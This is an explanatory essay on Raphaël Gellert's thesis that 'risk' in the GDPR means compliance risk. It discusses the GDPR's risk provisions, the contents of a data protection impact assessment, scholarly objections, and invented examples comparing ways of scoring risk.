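# Raphaël Gellert on the notion of risk in the GDPR

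## What the GDPR says about risk, and why it was disputed

In the abstract of *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert says that "risk" in the European Union's data protection law means "compliance risk". The less an organisation complies with the law, he argues, the worse the consequences for the rights of the people whose data it handles.

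The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It governs the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The data subject, the person the data are about, has rights against the controller, such as the right to see the data, correct them or object to their use. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, controllers had a general duty to notify the authorities of their processing. The EU's legislators concluded that this duty was burdensome and did not always protect people, so they replaced it with procedures aimed at the processing most likely to create a high risk.

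Gellert completed a doctorate on the same subject in 2017 at the Law, Science, Technology and Society group of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. According to the group's profile, *Raphael Gellert*, he was also a founder of its d.pia.lab, which studies impact assessments. Oxford University Press published his book *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* in 2020. Radboud University's staff page, *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)*, lists him as an assistant professor in ICT and private law who currently researches the digital economy.

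### Risk as a technical term

Specialists divide risk into several elements. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, start from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which defines risk as an "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Describing a risk in this way means identifying its source, the event that might happen, the consequences of that event and their likelihood. Severity is how bad the consequences would be.

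Suppose a clinic keeps patient records on an unencrypted laptop. The missing encryption is a source of risk, and the theft of the laptop would be an event. As a consequence, an employer might learn of a patient's diagnosis and find a reason to dismiss the patient. If the laptop held only appointment times, theft would be just as likely, but the consequences would be much less severe.

Risk assessment has three steps. The clinic identifies the risk (someone could steal the laptop, which would harm patients), analyses it by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluates it by comparing the result with a standard of what is acceptable. The clinic then treats the risk by encrypting the disk, no longer putting records on laptops, or accepting the risk. ISO 31000 calls the whole sequence "risk management". In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), Gellert used the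 term more narrowly, for the decision whether to go ahead, made after someone has assessed the benefits and harms. The distinction is worth keeping because a competent assessment can still be followed by a bad decision.

The ISO definition doesn't specify whose objectives are at stake. In a company's own risk register, they are normally the company's, such as profit, reputation and avoiding fines. The GDPR refers instead to "risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", or risk to rights for short. Generous insurance may leave a clinic with little to fear from a theft of patient data, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the patients.

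### The risk provisions

The official text of the GDPR on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, consists of binding numbered articles and the recitals before them, which explain the articles and guide their interpretation but create no duties of their own. Both refer to risk so often that *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR* (Efroni, Mischau and colleagues, 2019) takes ten pages to collect the passages.

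Article 24 sets out the controller's general duty to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that its processing complies with the GDPR. In choosing these measures, the controller must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, as well as the "risks of varying likelihood and severity" to people's rights and freedoms. A village choir and a hospital must both comply with the GDPR, but risk affects how much each has to do to comply.

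Article 25, on data protection by design, applies the same formula earlier, when the controller is still choosing its means of processing, and also lets the controller consider the state of the art and the cost. The measures must implement principles such as data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The article's second paragraph, which does not mention risk, requires that the controller by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose.

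Risk has a larger role in Article 32, which covers security, because it determines the level of protection required as well as the means of providing it. Controllers, and the processors that handle data on their behalf, must ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk", with particular attention to loss, alteration, destruction and unauthorised access. The same modest protection may therefore be lawful for a list of choir members but unlawful for psychiatric files.

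In other places risk works as a threshold. After a data breach the controller must notify the supervisory authority, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights. If a high risk is likely, it must generally tell the people affected too. Article 35 uses the same upper threshold for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the controller must carry out before starting any processing that is likely to result in a high risk. The article names three cases that always require one:

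- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data or criminal records;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Yet the GDPR does not define risk. Böröcz (2016), in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data*, complained that the text uses the term in many provisions without explaining what a risk to a right is or how to assess it. Kloza and colleagues still found the concept unclear in 2025, which they attributed partly to the novelty of the approach and a shortage of experience and authoritative guidance.

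The recitals partly define risk. Recital 75 connects it with processing that could lead to "physical, material or non-material damage", and gives a long list of examples. Some are consequences, such as discrimination or identity theft. Others are circumstances in which bad consequences become more likely or worse, such as the use of children's data or of data about very many people. Under Recital 76, controllers should determine the likelihood and severity of the risk from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and establish by an "objective assessment" whether there is a risk or a high risk.

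The GDPR's wording on risk is loose by ISO's standards. Likelihood should describe an event and its consequences, but under Recital 90 the controller is to assess the "likelihood and severity of the high risk". Nobody can rate a risk as high without first estimating its likelihood. Recital 84 lists the origin, nature, particularity and severity of the risk but omits likelihood. The GDPR also has no scale for rating risk and no rule for comparing a likely small harm with an unlikely serious one.

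### What an impact assessment must contain

Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents of a DPIA:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including, where applicable, the legitimate interest the controller pursues;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects;
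- the measures the controller plans in order to address the risks, including safeguards, security measures and mechanisms to protect personal data and demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

The controller must also seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of data subjects or their representatives. If the assessment indicates a high risk that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, it must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins. If the authority thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can also prohibit the processing.

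This list separates necessity and proportionality from risk, but its last item combines reducing risk with demonstrating compliance. Recital 84 also links the two, presenting the DPIA as a means to "enhance compliance". Gellert's thesis depends on whether risk and compliance are one subject or two.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities, drew up a *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) that gives an idea of how the contents fit together in practice. It opened the template to public consultation until 9 June 2026. Controllers first record the legal basis for the processing and the measures that support compliance. They then consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and how it affects people when it works as designed. The risk assessment section covers "non-default, accidental, unlawful, or abnormal events",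 including at least illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data. Under this layout, the harm from a credit-scoring system that works as its makers intended would belong under necessity and proportionality, and a leak of the scores under risk.

The form is optional, and the EDPB left controllers free to use whatever risk method they prefer in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). That may change under the proposed Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the EU's digital laws. The bill would introduce a common template and methodology, as well as EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA, the law firm Matheson explains in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*. The member states' governments agreed their position on the bill on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate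 with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### The dispute over the risk-based approach

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and people argued about risk throughout the negotiations and in the academic literature after 2016. This was partly because they used the name "risk-based approach" for two different proposals. In the modest version, every rule still applies to every controller, but a controller whose processing is riskier has to do more to make sure it complies. The ambitious version, which Gellert described in 2016, would replace principles such as data minimisation with an analysis of the benefits and harms of each processing operation. Some enthusiasts for "big data" wanted something close to this, arguing that the law should focus less on the collection of data and more on harmful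 uses.

Critics answered that the protection of personal data is a fundamental right, guaranteed to everyone by Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under a rights-based approach, a data subject has the same legal protection whether the risk is high or low. If protection is weaker where the risk looks small, it depends on an estimate usually made by the controller, who has a reason to estimate low. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired both the French data protection authority and the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, raised the objection before a French parliamentary commission during the negotiations. According to the lawyer Winston Maxwell, she thought risk analysis was useful for allocating resources but warned that relying on it too heavily could undermine fundamental rights.

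The Working Party adopted its formal answer, a thirteen-point statement, on 30 May 2014. Falque-Pierrotin (2014) enclosed it a month later with a letter to the US State Department. The authorities wrote that they had always supported a risk-based approach and that the 1995 directive already contained one, for example in its rules on security and sensitive data. They wanted a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance", but rejected the use of risk as an alternative to established rights and principles.

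The data subject's rights, such as access, erasure and objection, apply regardless of the level of risk. So do the basic principles, although the authorities conceded that words like "adequate" and "necessary" had always made them somewhat flexible. The measures a controller uses to meet its obligations can vary with risk, including impact assessments, security measures, certification and the form of its records. A small, simple, low-risk operation may not need all of these, but every controller must keep some documentation and remain accountable for compliance. Replacing names with codes does not by itself justify lighter requirements.

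According to the statement, privacy is the main right at risk, but free speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination can be too. The relevant effects range from those on the individual to a loss of trust in society at large. The assessment of risks to data subjects should leave out the controller's own legitimate interest, which belongs in the separate test of whether the processing has a lawful basis. Otherwise a lucrative database could be rated less risky than an unprofitable one that affects people in the same way.

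Supporters of risk management accepted more of the Working Party's position than the heated debate might suggest. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, adopted the Working Party's phrase about scalable compliance, and the Centre's *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) states that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations". But the Centre also described risk management as "fundamentally a balancing test". That need not contradict the Working Party if the controller does the balancing when deciding what to do about a risk it has already assessed, but the two positions conflict if the controller counts the benefits in the assessment itself.

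The division between fixed rights and variable compliance measures is probably too neat. Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that controllers have to calibrate the legal norms themselves to the risk, and noted that the Working Party had passed over a tension with the right of access. A right to obtain one's data is worth little if the controller has no workable system for finding them, yet a low-risk controller may put less effort into building such a system. Quelle mentions a commuter who asked a train operator for her travel data only so that her employer would refund the fares. Little was at stake, but by the Working Party's account her right was as strong as anyone's. Article 32 also fits the division poorly, because the obligation itself varies with the risk.

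Gellert had meanwhile questioned whether rights and risk were opposites. *Data protection: a risk regulation?* (2015) analysed data protection law as a way of regulating risks, whereas the classical explanation was based on informational privacy. He warned of the dangers of moving from the regulation of risk to regulation through risk. As an alternative, he explored the precautionary principle, which roughly means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. His 2016 article compared the rights-based and risk-based approaches and argued that both manage the risks of data processing through two balancing tests, the second of which comes with protective measures. The difference, he argued, is that the rights-based approach settles the matter once and for all at the outset, while the risk-based approach settles it case by case.

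The GDPR is closer to the modest version. In the abstract of *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk* (2017), Gellert wrote that the legislators had followed the Working Party and adopted a risk-based approach "limited to matters of compliance". The controversy had been about how far that approach should reach. But in *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation*, he observed that hardly anyone had examined the underlying notion of risk.

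## How Gellert arrives at compliance risk

Gellert first set out his answer as a hypothesis in the February 2017 conference paper, which takes up six pages in the peer-reviewed proceedings of a legal informatics symposium. A year later, *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* presents it in the abstract as one of the main findings. The argument starts from the wording of one sentence in Article 35.

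### The mismatch in Article 35(1)

A controller must carry out a DPIA when its processing is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". It must then assess the impact of the processing "on the protection of personal data". The condition covers every fundamental right, including free speech and protection from discrimination, but the assessment requirement mentions only data protection. A bank that plans to score loan applicants might need a DPIA because the scores could disadvantage immigrants. Read literally, the requirement would let the bank spend the whole assessment on whether it collects and stores the applicants' data properly.

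Claudia Quelle noticed the mismatch in her 2015 master's thesis at Tilburg University, where she compared the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. As Gellert reports her point, the wording might suggest that following the data protection principles is separate from reducing risks to people's rights. He thought this raised more questions than it answered. If the two are separate, how does reducing a risk to someone's rights differ from protecting their data? And what role do those rights have in a data protection assessment, which starts to look like a traditional compliance check?

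Other scholars dealt with the puzzle differently. In a short comment on the drafts, *The Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Quelle (2015) thought the DPIA could become a broad ethical and rights assessment overseen by a regulator. Böröcz recommended a unified understanding of risk to a right and risk to the right to data protection. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, mention the ambiguity Gellert found but decline to pursue it. They think the controller should assess the risk that its processing will violate anyone's fundamental rights, including those of people whose data it doesn't hold.

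The mismatch is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Article 35(7) expressly requires an assessment of the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms. A bank that ignored discrimination would therefore have an incomplete DPIA, whatever the first paragraph says. The article as a whole covers both data protection and rights but doesn't explain how they are related. Gellert's thesis is more convincing as an explanation of that relationship than as a reading of one awkward sentence.

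### Non-compliance as the event

In the 2018 abstract, Gellert describes his method as using the notions of risk and risk analysis to understand the GDPR. In effect, he takes the elements of a risk (its source, event, consequences, likelihood and severity) and looks for what corresponds to each in the law.

The event must be defined before its risk can be calculated. Yeung and Bygrave illustrate this with an example from the risk literature, in which a new water purification technology is toxic to fish and the lake to be purified holds 100 of them. A projected risk of 20% means an expected loss of 20 fish. That figure makes sense only because someone has already decided to count dead fish as the loss. Sampling could not settle whether to count the fish or the income of the people who catch them.

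On Gellert's reading, the event whose risk the controller assesses is a breach of the GDPR itself. The controller estimates the chances that the processing "will (not) comply with the GDPR", and how severe the non-compliance would be. It might, for example, keep data for too long, reuse them for an incompatible purpose or fail to answer a request for access. A more obvious choice of event would be a violation of someone's rights, in which case the controller would estimate, for instance, how likely its processing is to discriminate against people and how badly it would affect them.

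Gellert's term "compliance risk" is unfortunate, because in business it usually means the organisation's own exposure to fines, claims and a damaged reputation. Kloza and colleagues treat that risk as a separate matter, with which the GDPR isn't directly concerned. Gellert also leaves it aside and measures severity by what non-compliance does to data subjects. He argued that the negative consequences of non-compliance amount to violations of fundamental rights, which brings data subjects' rights back into the analysis.

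Suppose an insurer has no routine for deleting old medical records. The missing routine is the source of the risk, and the event is keeping a record longer than the law allows. Years later, an underwriter reads in that record about an illness that has since been cured and refuses the person cover. The refusal is a consequence, and its effect on the person's life determines the severity.

The abstract's claim that lower compliance means higher consequences for data subjects' rights is stronger than this chain of events supports. It is better read as a general tendency, because some breaches of the GDPR hurt nobody. For example, a firm that handles its customers' data properly but neglects its internal register of processing has complied less than it should, with no obvious effect on any customer.

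Gellert's 2020 book gives a better reason for choosing non-compliance as the event. Tomíšek (2022), a Czech lawyer, summarises it in a review, *Gellert, R.: The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection*. A DPIA is meant to find suitable measures for implementing the data protection principles and the GDPR's more specific duties, so it should examine the risk that the controller will breach them or carry them out badly. It covers risks to people's rights only secondarily, as the impact of each possible breach. Tomíšek found this persuasive, and it's probably the strongest argument for the thesis because it is based on the assessment's purpose.

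Its premise is open to dispute, though. Under Article 35(7), the measures must address the risks to people as well as demonstrate compliance. Recital 28, which Efroni and colleagues include in their collection, similarly says that replacing names with codes can both reduce the risks to data subjects and help controllers meet their obligations. A measure can serve both aims without the aims being the same.

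The last step is to decide whether and how to go ahead. Gellert called this risk management, in the narrow sense he had used in 2016, and cited a Royal Society study group that described risk management as a technique for evaluating risks against likely benefits. In making this decision, the controller has to take into account the possible violations of people's rights. The insurer might introduce automatic deletion, restrict who can open old files, or abandon the archive.

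An ordinary risk manager can also accept a risk because the benefits are worth it. A controller can't use the archive's profits to justify a breach it knows about, and Gellert insisted that the data protection principles hold in all situations. So the controller can only decide about breaches that might happen despite reasonable precautions, or about cases where the law is unclear. Kloza and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires controllers to assess risks in a DPIA but imposes no general obligation to treat them, although the result should inform the choice of measures. Gellert relies on the management step to bring in the full range of rights, but the GDPR regulates that step rather lightly.

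### Legal rules and technical estimates

Critics of the risk-based approach had tended to see rights and risk estimates as opposed, because a right is either respected or violated, while risk is a matter of degree. Yeung and Bygrave explain that the combination seems strange to a human rights lawyer because any violation of a fundamental right is a serious moral wrong, and such wrongs are not easy to rank from trivial to serious.

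In Gellert's account, the law defines the event, which is the breaking of a rule, and the assessor estimates its likelihood and severity. A figure of 30% is the chance that a rule will be broken, so nobody has to say that a right has been 30% violated. Severity is still hard to quantify, because the assessor has to decide whether, for example, exposing someone's diagnosis is worse than denying them a loan.

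Defining the event by law also limits the assessor's discretion. Tomíšek reports that Gellert stresses in his book the subjective side of risk management, in which the assessor chooses which risks to consider and then weights them, often without an objective basis. If the events are breaches of the GDPR, the legislature has already chosen most of the risks, but it has given much less help with weighting them. Yeung and Bygrave, citing the same book, say the GDPR offers guidance mainly on sources of risk and leaves the consequences and the methods of assessing harm largely undefined.

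Assessing compliance risk is still more than going through a legal checklist. Nwankwo (2021), in *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, quotes an earlier definition by the legal scholar Paul De Hert, who for simplicity equated a data protection impact assessment with checking the legal requirements. Nwankwo objects that a risk management tool should also make controllers anticipate threats and plan for them. Gellert's version can partly meet this objection. Besides checking that the insurer has a deletion policy, the assessor has to consider how likely the staff are to ignore it and what would happen to the policyholders if they did. Malgieri and co-authors describe something similar when they write that measuring the potential impact of legal violations on fundamental rights has become part of compliance under many laws.

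### Two operations compared

The choice of event can reverse the order in which a controller ranks its risks. The following example is invented and doesn't come from Gellert. A company runs two operations. Operation A keeps customers' location data for years after it has any use for them. The company's lawyers put the chance that this is unlawful at 90%, but the chance that a customer will lose money because of it is 1%. Operation B collects little data and deletes it promptly, so the chance of non-compliance is 2%. It handles payments, however, and the chance that a customer will lose money to fraud is 5%. Each risk has a severity of 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, and its score is likelihood multiplied by severity.

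| | Counting only financial loss | Counting non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 | 0.90 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Operation B | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 |

B is five times as risky as A if only financial loss counts, but A is 45 times as risky as B if non-compliance counts. Severity is the same in all four calculations, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of event. A company that counted only financial loss would focus on B, and A would still hold a long record of where its customers sleep, worship and see a doctor.

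The GDPR doesn't prescribe multiplication, and Gellert doesn't propose it in the conference paper or in the abstract of the 2018 article. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) lists scenario analyses and risk matrices among the methods in use. A 2015 draft from the US standards agency NIST contained a mathematical formula for privacy risk, based on likelihood and impact, but Nwankwo doubts that such values carry over easily to rights and freedoms. The example doesn't depend on multiplication, because with severity fixed, any method that rates a likelier event as riskier will produce the same reversal.

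The argument depends on comparing compliance risk with a very narrow alternative, one that doesn't count the loss of privacy as a harm in itself. An assessor who did count it would also rank A above B, without using the idea of compliance. B also shows a gap in Gellert's measure. B has a 5% chance of financial loss but only a 2% chance of non-compliance, so at least three of those five percentage points must arise while B is complying with the law, and Gellert's measure would miss them.

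The 90% also differs from the probability of a future event such as a laptop theft, because a court could in principle decide today whether the planned retention period is lawful. The figure reflects the lawyers' uncertainty. If they were certain that the period was unlawful, there would be nothing to estimate and the company would have to change its plan. Yeung and Bygrave likewise hold that operations that clearly violate fundamental rights cannot lawfully proceed, and they see borderline cases as the main focus of Article 35. Estimates of compliance risk are therefore most useful where the law is uncertain, or where a lawful plan might go wrong in practice.

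### Can measures vary while duties stay the same?

Gellert concluded that compliance risk reconciles the rights-based and risk-based approaches. The principles apply in every situation, as the rights-based approach requires, while controllers manage the risks they create and consider the wider effects on people's rights. The Working Party had similarly distinguished fixed rights from variable compliance measures in 2014, as did the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2016).

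Quelle (2017) argued in *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law* that this division is impossible. She wrote that if the law requires controllers to adjust their compliance measures to risk, their legal obligations can't remain unaffected.

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data no longer than necessary. The village choir clears its membership list once a year, which seems reasonable for names and phone numbers, but a singer who left in January is still on the list in November. If the choir has broken the law, its duty was as strict as a hospital's, and it breached that duty by following the lighter routine it was permitted to use. If it hasn't, its duty was less strict than a hospital's, and risk has changed the duty itself.

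Gellert's texts can be used to answer Quelle, although the conference paper can't have been written as a reply, since it appeared five months before she posted her chapter. The clearest statement is in the 2020 book, where, according to Tomíšek, Gellert holds that the GDPR doesn't take the risk-based approach to its logical end. Controllers can't use risk to decide whether to have a legal ground for processing, limit the data they collect or inform people, only how to do these things. Tomíšek adds that Gellert considers a fixed minimum justified because data protection is a fundamental right, but thinks some of the basic principles may be less universal than they look.

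Whether Gellert's reply answers Quelle depends on the duty. Her chapter in *Data Protection and Privacy* (edited by Leenes, van Brakel and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes obligations that require a risk-oriented result, those that require a risk-oriented effort, and those that aren't oriented to risk at all. Gellert's reply works well for the last group. When a singer asks for a copy of her data, the choir has to provide it, just as a hospital would. The choir can search a spreadsheet by hand and the hospital may need a purpose-built system, but either one breaks the same rule if it fails to produce the data. The tension Quelle saw with the right of access is a good reason to worry that the singer won't get her data, but it doesn't show that her right to the data is weaker.

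An Austrian decision suggests another way to keep the duties constant. In a case involving Google, the data protection authority held that under Articles 5(2) and 24(1) a higher risk calls for a higher standard of evidence of compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its analysis of the decision, *What Happened to the Risk-Based Approach to Data Transfers?*, that the authority refused to apply a risk-based approach to the rules on sending data abroad. Quelle's objection would be much weaker if risk changed only the standard of evidence, but Article 24 makes the measures depend on risk too.

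The reply fails for duties of effort. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the GDPR is meant to mitigate risks, not eliminate them, so a data breach doesn't by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. The Court reached this result by interpreting Articles 24 and 32 together (European Law Blog, 2024). The duty of security is a duty to have appropriate measures, with no separate, unchanging duty behind it. A choir and a hospital could therefore suffer the same theft through the same weak password, and only the hospital would have broken the law.

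Gellert came close to conceding this in the conference paper, where he wrote that addressing possible violations of people's rights helps to determine "in practice" what it means to be compliant. If so, risk helps to determine what the law requires of a particular controller, as Quelle said. Gellert can still answer those who wanted to replace the principles with an analysis of benefits and harms, because he can maintain that every principle binds every controller. But he can't also maintain that the principles require the same of everyone. The reconciliation holds for whether a duty exists, but only sometimes for how much the controller must do to meet it.

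This creates a problem for the thesis. Compliance risk is the chance that a controller will fail to comply, but under Articles 24 and 32 a controller complies if its measures are appropriate to the risk. If "risk" also meant compliance risk in those articles, the hospital would need to know its chance of breaking the law before it could work out what the law required. To avoid this circularity, it would first have to estimate directly how likely a theft of its files is and how the theft would affect its patients.

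## Which harm is being weighed

To estimate how a theft of its files would affect patients, the hospital needs some idea of what counts as harm. According to Kloza and colleagues, the English text of the GDPR never uses that word. It uses "damage", "loss", "infringement" and "violation" instead, which people often treat as interchangeable although they differ. In the debate about Gellert's thesis, "harm" can mean at least four things.

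### Four meanings of harm

An infringement of the GDPR is a breach of its rules, whether or not anyone suffers from it. An interference with a fundamental right affects something the EU's Charter protects, such as private life or free speech. The law can justify an interference, and only an unjustified one violates the right. Damage is what a person suffers as a result, and Recital 75 divides it into physical damage (such as an injury), material damage (such as lost wages) and non-material damage (such as distress). The organisation can also suffer a loss, through fines, claims or a worse reputation.

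Each of these can occur without some of the others, as four invented cases from the hospital illustrate.

| What happens | Breach of the GDPR | Interference with a right | Damage to a person | Loss to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital leaves an operation out of its register of processing | Yes | No | No | Possibly a fine |
| A clerk with far too much access reads a neighbour's file, and nobody finds out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
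| Thieves get past good security and blackmail a patient | Not by the hospital | Yes | Yes | Costs and reputation |
| The hospital reports a driver's epilepsy, as national law requires, and the driver loses his job | No | Yes, but justified | Yes | No |

Gellert takes likelihood from the first column and severity mainly from the second. Damage counts as far as it shows how badly a breach affected someone's rights, and the hospital's own losses don't count. His measure would therefore capture the clerk's case but miss those of the blackmailed patient and the driver, who are much worse off than the neighbour.

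Recital 75 doesn't settle which kind of harm assessors should weigh. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, point out that its examples include damage (financial loss), violations (discrimination), being deprived of one's rights, and the mere processing of sensitive data. They call the list confused but welcome it because it leaves room for a reading that goes beyond damage. In its 2014 statement, the Article 29 Working Party had also rejected an approach that looks only at damage. Lost money and medical injuries are the easiest kinds of harm to measure, so an assessor who counted only damage would tend to overlook harms such as people becoming afraid to speak freely.

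### Sources of risk and consequences of harm

Gellert finds that the GDPR gives guidance mainly on sources of risk. This finding rests on a distinction in his 2020 book, which Yeung and Bygrave report as one between "toxicological" factors, the sources of risk, and "epidemiological" factors, the consequences of harm. A toxicologist studies what makes a substance dangerous, while an epidemiologist studies who falls ill and how often.

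The three cases in which Article 35 always requires a DPIA illustrate the imbalance. For instance, a controller can know that it is monitoring a public square on a large scale without knowing whether people will stop going to demonstrations there. The case on automated evaluation mentions significant effects on people, but doesn't specify which effects or how to compare them.

This finding complicates Gellert's thesis. A controller can learn a lot about how likely a breach is from the sources of risk, such as how many staff can open the files and how old the software is. Severity depends on the consequences, on which the law gives the least guidance. Without that guidance, a controller will probably judge severity by the sources too, and call a risk severe because it involves 50,000 health records. Two operations on the same records would then get the same score, even if one could lead to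 patients losing their jobs and the other could only lead to them getting an unwanted reminder.

Yeung and Bygrave add that private organisations rarely have much experience with fundamental rights, because the main human rights instruments chiefly bind states. As a practical remedy, Kloza and colleagues propose a database of negative consequences, with tags for details such as the type of data subject and any vulnerability. A controller planning a service for children could filter it for past harms to children. This would help identify consequences, but somebody would still have to weigh them.

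Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) ask in a French follow-up, *Et si ça tournait mal ?*, whether the risk in question is a restriction of people's rights or whatever could go wrong with the processing. They argue for a comprehensive understanding of risk, considerably wider than Gellert's.

### The wording and role of risk

In their English article, Kloza and colleagues complain that people frequently confuse risk to rights with "non-compliance risk", which they define almost word for word as Gellert did in 2017. They report that scholars think limiting risk in this way goes "against both the wording and the role of the concept in the GDPR". The footnote cites both Gellert and a 2020 chapter by Katerina Demetzou, which makes it look as if the two agree. But the criticism contradicts Gellert's thesis, so it can hardly be his and very probably comes from Demetzou's chapter.

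The same article reserves "compliance risk" for the organisation's own exposure, which Gellert also leaves aside. The fines two Belgian airports received in 2022 for inadequate DPIAs are an example of this risk. EU law often requires organisations to assess harm to others instead. A developer's environmental assessment, for example, describes a project's effects on the environment, not on the developer. The objection that concerns Gellert is the one about wording and role.

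Demetzou's *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (2019) had already examined the role and scope of risk in the GDPR for evidence of what the legislators intended. The wording is a problem for Gellert because the GDPR refers to a risk to "rights and freedoms", and Recital 4 lists freedom of religion, free expression and a fair trial among the rights it respects. If the legislators had meant the chance of an infringement, they could have written "infringement", as they did in the article on compensation.

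The role of risk in breach notification is a bigger problem. After a data breach, the controller has to decide whether a risk to people is likely and, if so, notify the authority. Suppose thieves have copied the hospital's files despite good security. The hospital may not have infringed the GDPR, and the chance that it will do so in future has nothing to do with whether the thieves will blackmail patients. So "risk" in this provision has to mean possible harm to people.

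Gellert's best reply would be to limit the thesis to the DPIA. He developed it from Article 35, and he says in the abstract of *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the DPIA contains key elements for understanding risk because it is the first risk management tool in EU data protection law. This reply would defend the thesis as an account of what a DPIA is for, but not as an account of risk in the GDPR as a whole, which is the subject given in the article's title. Demetzou seems to be right about the wider claim.

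Her position may be closer to Gellert's than the objection suggests. Radboud University's notice of her doctoral defence on 2 March 2026, *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, gives the thesis's subtitle as "The Risk of Violation of the Right to Data Protection". Malgieri and Santos group Demetzou with her supervisor, Mireille Hildebrandt, as scholars who emphasise that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) looks for violations of rights and doesn't require proof of harm. Demetzou and Gellert, then, are both more interested in a legal wrong than in the damage it causes. They could still disagree about the hospital's incomplete register, which breaches the GDPR without obviously violating anybody's right.

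### Can a wrong be more or less severe?

Yeung and Bygrave object that violations of fundamental rights are serious wrongs and hard to rank. Their objection applies to any attempt to score risks to rights, including Gellert's. They accept that violations differ, since some are deliberate, some affect whole populations, and reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one letter. But they don't think such differences are enough to place violations on a neat scale.

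They therefore reserve risk assessment for borderline cases, such as when a technology affects people in a new way. The safeguards in these cases have to be stronger the more likely and severe the possible violation is. A clear violation is unlawful however low its risk score. Their example is a plan to make smart home assistants record and analyse everything a household says in order to target advertising.

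Malgieri and Santos take this to mean that risk is uncertainty about what the law requires. They object that controllers could then judge risk by little more than how closely a plan resembles a clear violation, and that people disagree about which violations are clear.

Their own solution is to measure interferences. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd interferes more, filming them through a living-room window more still, and filming them in the toilet is among the worst cases. An interference has a degree of seriousness even before it reaches the point where a court will call it a violation. The CJEU regularly reasons this way. In its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, on the retention of communications data, it spoke of "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and comparing it with the importance of the public interest.

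Gellert could adopt this answer without changing much. Whether the clerk's access breaches the GDPR is a yes-or-no question, while the seriousness of the interference depends on whether the clerk reads one appointment or a whole psychiatric history. If Gellert adopted it, Yeung and Bygrave's objection would be much less damaging to his thesis. But a lawful operation can also interfere seriously with a right, and a measure that starts from breaches won't count that interference.

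Gellert once had doubts about combining risks and rights. In *A risk to a right?*, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) warned that merging the two could change the meaning of both in ways that were hard to predict. They asked whether the DPIA, in the form then proposed, might itself endanger privacy and data protection, and they looked to environmental governance and the courts for better models. The announcement of van Dijk's later d.pia.lab seminar, *A Risk to a Right*, repeats the warning that the combination can have undesirable consequences for data subjects.

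The compliance-risk thesis leaves the content of the rules to the law, so a controller can't redefine a right by giving it a low score. But the controller still estimates the risk, and unlike a court, it has a stake in the outcome. A court also hears the person affected, whereas Article 35 requires a controller to seek data subjects' views only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests.

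### Harm from lawful processing

The driver with epilepsy is the hardest kind of case for Gellert, because the processing harms the driver even though it complies with the law. PANELFIT's *The notion of risk*, part of the guidelines from an EU-funded project on data protection in research, explains why such cases matter by contrasting data protection with cybersecurity, where an organisation defends itself against attackers. In data protection the organisation has to protect people from its own processing, so the event of concern may be the processing itself, with a likelihood of 100%.

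Imagine a register of unpaid debts that landlords consult before letting a flat. The entries are accurate, the register has a sound legal basis, and it deletes old debts on time. Its lawyers put the chance of a breach at 1%, but it's practically certain that some people will be refused a home. With a severity of 3 on the four-point scale, the score is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 if the event is a breach and 1 × 3 = 3 if the event is a refusal. For any harm of this kind,

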